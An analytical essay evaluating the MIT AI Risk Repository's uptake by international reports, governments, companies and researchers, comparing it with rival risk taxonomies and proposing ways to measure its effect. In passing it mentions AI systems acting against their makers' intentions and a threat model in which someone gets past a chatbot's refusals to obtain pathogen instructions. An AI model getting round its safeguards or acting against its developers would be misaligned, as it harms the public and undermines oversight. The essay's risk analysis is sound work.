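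The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended comprehensive taxonomies as a way to identify risks from the earliest stages of design, before there is a finished model to test. The Initiative counts this edition among its citations. The citation is most likely in a table of risk-management practices, which gives one source as an example of both a risk taxonomy and an AI risk register. If that source is the Repository, it does not fit the report's own definition of a register, which also records each risk's priority, its owner and the plan for reducing it. A company could start a register by copying entries from the Repository, but it would have to add that information itself.

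The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the Repository in four places. Twice it lists the Repository with other taxonomies, including Weidinger's, as a way to identify risks. It describes such lists as a starting point for working out which risks matter in a particular application, which is a fair account of what the Repository can do. It also cites the Repository for the remark that AI has too many uses and risks for testers to anticipate every failure, and cites it with three other sources for the claim that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a system behaves in practice. The Repository is weak support for the claim about benchmarks, since it contains no tests of AI systems.

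All of this counts as attention, because neither report is organised by the Repository's categories. The 2026 report covers eight risks in three groups of its own: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has separate sections for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, which the Repository puts in one subdomain. Separate sections make sense for policymakers, because software companies and companies that sell synthetic DNA need different rules.

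The reports also use their own vocabulary. The 2025 report divides privacy risks into leaks of training data, leaks of information that people supply while using a system, and deliberate abuse, such as tracking a person across online platforms, but the Repository does not include large-scale surveillance in its privacy category. A footnote in the 2026 report explains that it uses "systemic risks" for harm from the widespread use of AI across society, while the EU AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The Repository was meant to reduce this kind of confusion, though it could not be expected to change the wording of the Act, which was already in force when the Repository appeared.

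The citations are not fully independent either. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the Repository paper and the 2026 report, and Bengio has written a testimonial for the project. The 2025 report is also one of the Repository's 74 source documents. The citations are not improper, since a small group of specialists writes much of the literature on AI risk, but they are weaker evidence of reach than citations from people with no connection to the project.

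### Governments

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says governments use its work to survey risks and policies, inform risk assessments and provide a shared reference. The five examples of use it has selected are a framework of controls, a set of open-source tools, a comparison of AI developers' safety frameworks, a governance toolkit and a collection of incidents. None is a law, a regulation or an official decision. The six people whose testimonials it publishes work for universities, companies and a non-profit. The closest to government is Geoffrey Schaefer of Leidos, a large contractor to US agencies. He calls the Repository "a key anchor" in his AI governance work.

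Governments have influenced the Repository by writing some of its source documents, but this does not show that the Repository has influenced governments. The governance map can also give a false impression of influence. A language model can file a US bill under the project's category "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" even if the legislators who wrote the bill have never heard of that category.

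In Australia, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* summarises the international report for local readers. An official could find the Repository through that report's references, but this does not show that any official has done so. The report makes no specific policy recommendations and presents the Repository as one of several places to start.

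People also carry ideas between the project and governments. Peter Wallich, an adviser to the Initiative, was a senior risk adviser at the UK's AI Security Institute, and as a civil servant he prepared briefings for senior officials on the risks of advanced AI. Such contacts may matter more than citations, but there is little public record of them.

Adoption by a government would be easy to recognise. A health department might use the 24 subdomains as headings when assessing a diagnostic tool, or a regulator might ask companies to report incidents under them. Adoption would have an effect if, for example, the department watched how doctors used the tool because of the heading on overreliance, and delayed the purchase because of what it saw.

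### Companies and auditors

Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, is the clearest case of a company adopting the work. Its Harmonized Controls Framework links more than 100 regulations to over 80 risk scenarios and over 100 controls, which are checks or actions that keep a risk within limits. The company drew on both the taxonomy of mitigations and the Repository. Ian Eisenberg, its head of AI, describes the Repository in his testimonial as a structured starting point for the company's own risk taxonomy.

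Credo AI adapted the 24 subdomains and has more than three times as many scenarios, presumably because a customer needs to match each control to a specific problem. In his 2024 interview, Slattery had said that the work would need "some modification" before most audiences could use it.

Credo AI is also the case with the best evidence that the work had an effect, since Eisenberg describes a product shaped partly by the project's work. But nobody knows what the company would have built without that work, and Eisenberg does not mention a customer that made a different decision because of it.

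Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of AI companies, academics and civil society groups, has used the Repository's taxonomy to sort incidents. Madhu Srikumar, its head of AI safety governance, says this helps the organisation track patterns and gives policy discussions a firmer basis. If some of the same incidents are also classified in the Initiative's own Tracker, the project could compare the two sets of classifications to see how often the organisations choose the same category.

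IBM's open-source software toolkit, Risk Atlas Nexus, links related entries in several risk taxonomies, including the Repository's, so that users who know one can find the matching part of another. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, another organisation has added the Repository's taxonomies to a governance toolkit called ResAI. The Initiative also mentions auditors among its users, but its selected examples do not include an audit.

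The Initiative collected the testimonials and chose which to publish, so they don't show how most users find the work, and they would leave out anyone who gave up on the database. Some of the endorsers have also worked with the project, including Eisenberg and Srikumar, whom Saeri and colleagues list as co-authors on the expert survey. Their accounts may still be accurate, since people who find a tool useful are more likely to join its projects. Eisenberg's and Srikumar's testimonials are also the most informative of the six, because they describe specific things their organisations did. Others are closer to general praise, such as that of Kevin Fumai, a lawyer at Oracle, who recommends the Repository for teaching people about AI risk.

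The companies that build the most capable AI systems have been a harder audience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a table of the risks that 12 developers cover in their safety frameworks:

- Eleven cover biological or chemical weapons.
- Two, Nvidia and Cohere, cover discrimination.
- None covers job losses, environmental harm or the concentration of power.

Several developers added risks to their frameworks in 2025, such as harmful manipulation and AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. Both subjects were already prominent in AI safety research, so there is no particular reason to credit the Repository for the additions. The remaining gaps are not clearly a failure of the project either, since developers write these frameworks mainly to prevent catastrophes.

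### Safety researchers

Adoption is easiest to trace among researchers because they have to describe their methods. It also helps that the Initiative publishes most of its work under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. In most of the known examples, researchers used the work to sort data. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* used the categories to code the annual filings of US-listed companies, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* reused the Repository's labels. Popchanovska and colleagues extended the mitigation taxonomy with responses to real incidents.

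Popchanovska and colleagues also show how easily users can misunderstand the Repository. Their introduction calls it a source of real incidents, but it contains possible risks from published frameworks, and the incidents came from other databases. They criticise it for concentrating on the developers of AI models and overlooking smaller organisations that use the models and people who are affected without being customers. This is a fair criticism of the catalogue of mitigations, as the team has acknowledged, but less fair to the Repository, which includes overreliance by users, job losses among workers and surveillance of citizens. The Repository does not, however, advise small organisations on what to do about these risks.

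Researchers can also use the taxonomy to look for gaps in other work, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* recommended. The comparison of safety frameworks, one of the Initiative's five examples, drew on the project's work. Others value the Repository as a reading list. Taniel Yusef of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who was not involved in the research, told MIT CSAIL at the launch that studies of AI in weapons and military decisions are hard to find, and that having them to hand makes it easier to explain technical risks to people without a technical background.

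The Repository's largest applications by volume are in the project's own work on incidents, laws and company documents. It has clearly met Slattery's aim of supporting the team's research.

Another early hope was that the work would help people evaluate AI systems. Soroush Pour, a co-author whose company tests such systems, said at the launch that evaluators do not know which risks to look for without a comprehensive database. The 24 subdomains outline those risks but do not specify what to type into a chatbot or which answers count as failures.

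### Rival lists

Some other risk lists were written for testing. The best known include AIR 2024, which Yi Zeng and colleagues derived from government and company policies, and AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. IBM publishes an AI Risk Atlas for people who build or buy AI systems. The schemes from AIAAIC (a public record of AI incidents and controversies) and the OECD start from reported harm. The table includes Popchanovska and colleagues' assessments of both.

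| Scheme | Starting material | What it does that the Repository does not | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | 8 government and 16 company policies | Traces 314 narrow categories to existing rules, with a matching benchmark of 5,694 prompts | Covers only what the policies mention |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Risks that IBM has identified | Marks whether generative AI creates a risk, makes it worse or merely shares it with older systems | Reflects one company's view |
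| MLCommons AILuminate | 12 hazards that can appear in a chatbot's answers | Grades AI models | Misses harm that no single answer reveals |
| AIAAIC taxonomy | More than 2,000 real incidents | Starts from harm to people, including those who never used the system | Gives little technical detail about prevention |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | News reports, collected in near real time | Gives governments a common basis for comparing incidents | Does not link particular failures to tested remedies |

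The Repository's advantage over all five is its breadth. Slattery and colleagues list some of its rivals (AILuminate, the AIAAIC taxonomy and AIR 2024) among their source documents.

A company building a chatbot for teenagers, for example, would do best to use both the MLCommons benchmark and the Repository. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the benchmark as testing a model's answers on hazards such as child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm. The company could use it to measure how often its chatbot answers questions about self-harm badly. The Repository has one broad subdomain for toxic content and could not produce such a measurement. But it covers the risks that teenagers may become emotionally dependent on the chatbot or let it make important decisions for them, which a test of single answers would miss.

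Uptake is hard to compare because running a benchmark is a different kind of use from consulting a database. The international reports offer one small comparison. The 2025 report described the MLCommons benchmark in its main text as a recent advance and cited taxonomies in a table of practices. The 2026 report recommended four taxonomies without preferring any: the Repository, Weidinger's, AIAAIC's and a taxonomy of social harms by Renee Shelby and colleagues.

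### Objections to risk catalogues

The Queensland and MIT researchers said there were too many inconsistent taxonomies, and they published three more, covering causes, domains and mitigations. Users of their work have added to the total. Credo AI wrote its own taxonomy, and the international report has its own groups.

The Repository makes the existing lists easier to compare. Matching the categories of 74 documents directly with one another would take 2,701 comparisons (74 × 73 ÷ 2). Matching each document to a common set of categories takes only 74, and the team has already done nearly all of them. A reader who knows Weidinger's taxonomy can therefore find the corresponding parts of the others. The matches are only as good as the coding, and two entries in the same subdomain may still describe different things. Even so, the Repository is useful in a way that another independent taxonomy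 would not be.

Listing risks also hides differences in their severity. An entry about noisy training data and one about an engineered pandemic each take up one row of the spreadsheet. In 2024 the team had no way to address this. The survey of 272 experts now gives a severity estimate for each subdomain, but this only partly solves the problem because all risks within a subdomain share one rating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published four months before the survey, named prioritizing risks as a key challenge for policymakers, and Repository users still have to do much of that work themselves.

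Engineers complain instead that broad categories do not help them build or test anything. They often work from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they have access to and which steps they would take. For example, someone with basic scientific training might get past a chatbot's refusals, obtain instructions for growing a pathogen and buy the materials. A tester can check the first two steps, and a government can make the last one harder. The category "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" is not specific enough for either purpose. The 2026 report describes Anthropic and Meta as using threat models, and treats threat models and taxonomies as separate methods for identifying risks.

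A taxonomy can help a team decide which threat models to write. That is a reasonable defence of taxonomies, but the harder part of the work comes afterwards. Even the right category does not guarantee a good test. The 2026 report cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A developer with "false or misleading information" on its checklist could have run those benchmarks, seen good scores and marked the risk as checked.

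The hardest objection to answer is that a popular reference list can come to define its subject, so that a company treats anything outside the 24 subdomains as no risk. A regulator that copied the list into a rule would make this worse, because companies would then have a legal reason to consider only those 24.

The project's statistics could also start to reflect its own influence. If ten new frameworks copied all 24 subdomains and the team added them to the Repository, average coverage would rise from 8.4 subdomains to about 10.3 without any new research. The team could prevent this by marking documents that build on the Repository and leaving them out of the averages.

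A list can also widen people's idea of what counts as a risk, as the subdomains for AI welfare and multi-agent risks may do. But the team cannot revise the categories freely, because the Tracker and the governance map depend on stable categories to compare one year with another. Each change therefore becomes more disruptive for users as more people adopt the list. The team could reduce this problem by regularly publishing the entries that fit the current categories badly and changing the categories only at announced intervals.

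### How people work with these tools

Page views and testimonials do not show how people use a risk list after opening it. A study under way at the MIT AI Risk Initiative, led by research fellow Peter Vartarian, may help. The Initiative calls it the first "ecosystem-wide" study of how people use AI-incident data, but its description gives no results. Because the study covers databases of reported incidents, it may not explain how people use lists of possible risks, but it could show whether users apply anything they find to their own work.

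Related research suggests that how a tool presents risks makes a difference. In 2024, Zijie Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, which shows people relevant news reports and possible harms while they write instructions for an AI application. In a study with 42 participants, people were better at identifying harms on their own after using it. The result may not apply to the Repository, because Farsight shows a few examples to people already working on a product, while the Repository's users have to find the relevant rows among 1,725.

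Even a list that people use faithfully may not improve outcomes, and studies of surgical checklists have had mixed results. In 2009, Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths after 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists. Avoided AI failures are harder to count than deaths within a month of surgery, because a company that avoids a rare failure may never know that it did. Anyone who wants to measure the Repository's effect will need to look at earlier steps, such as which risks a team identifies and which tests it adds.

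If authors have been using the Repository to avoid gaps, frameworks written after August 2024 should cover more subdomains than earlier ones of the same type. As a first check, the team could use the Repository's spreadsheet to compare general reviews from before and after that date. A rise in coverage would be weak evidence of an effect, since the whole field has been growing and authors might have broadened their lists anyway.

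An experiment would be more convincing, and the Queensland psychologists have the training to run one. They could give product teams the same description of a new AI system and let half of them consult the Repository before listing its risks. Independent specialists would then judge the lists without knowing which teams had used the Repository. They would need to count the serious risks that only one group found, rather than all the risks listed, because people given 24 headings will tend to write something under each. The researchers would also need to return some months later to see which teams had changed their products.
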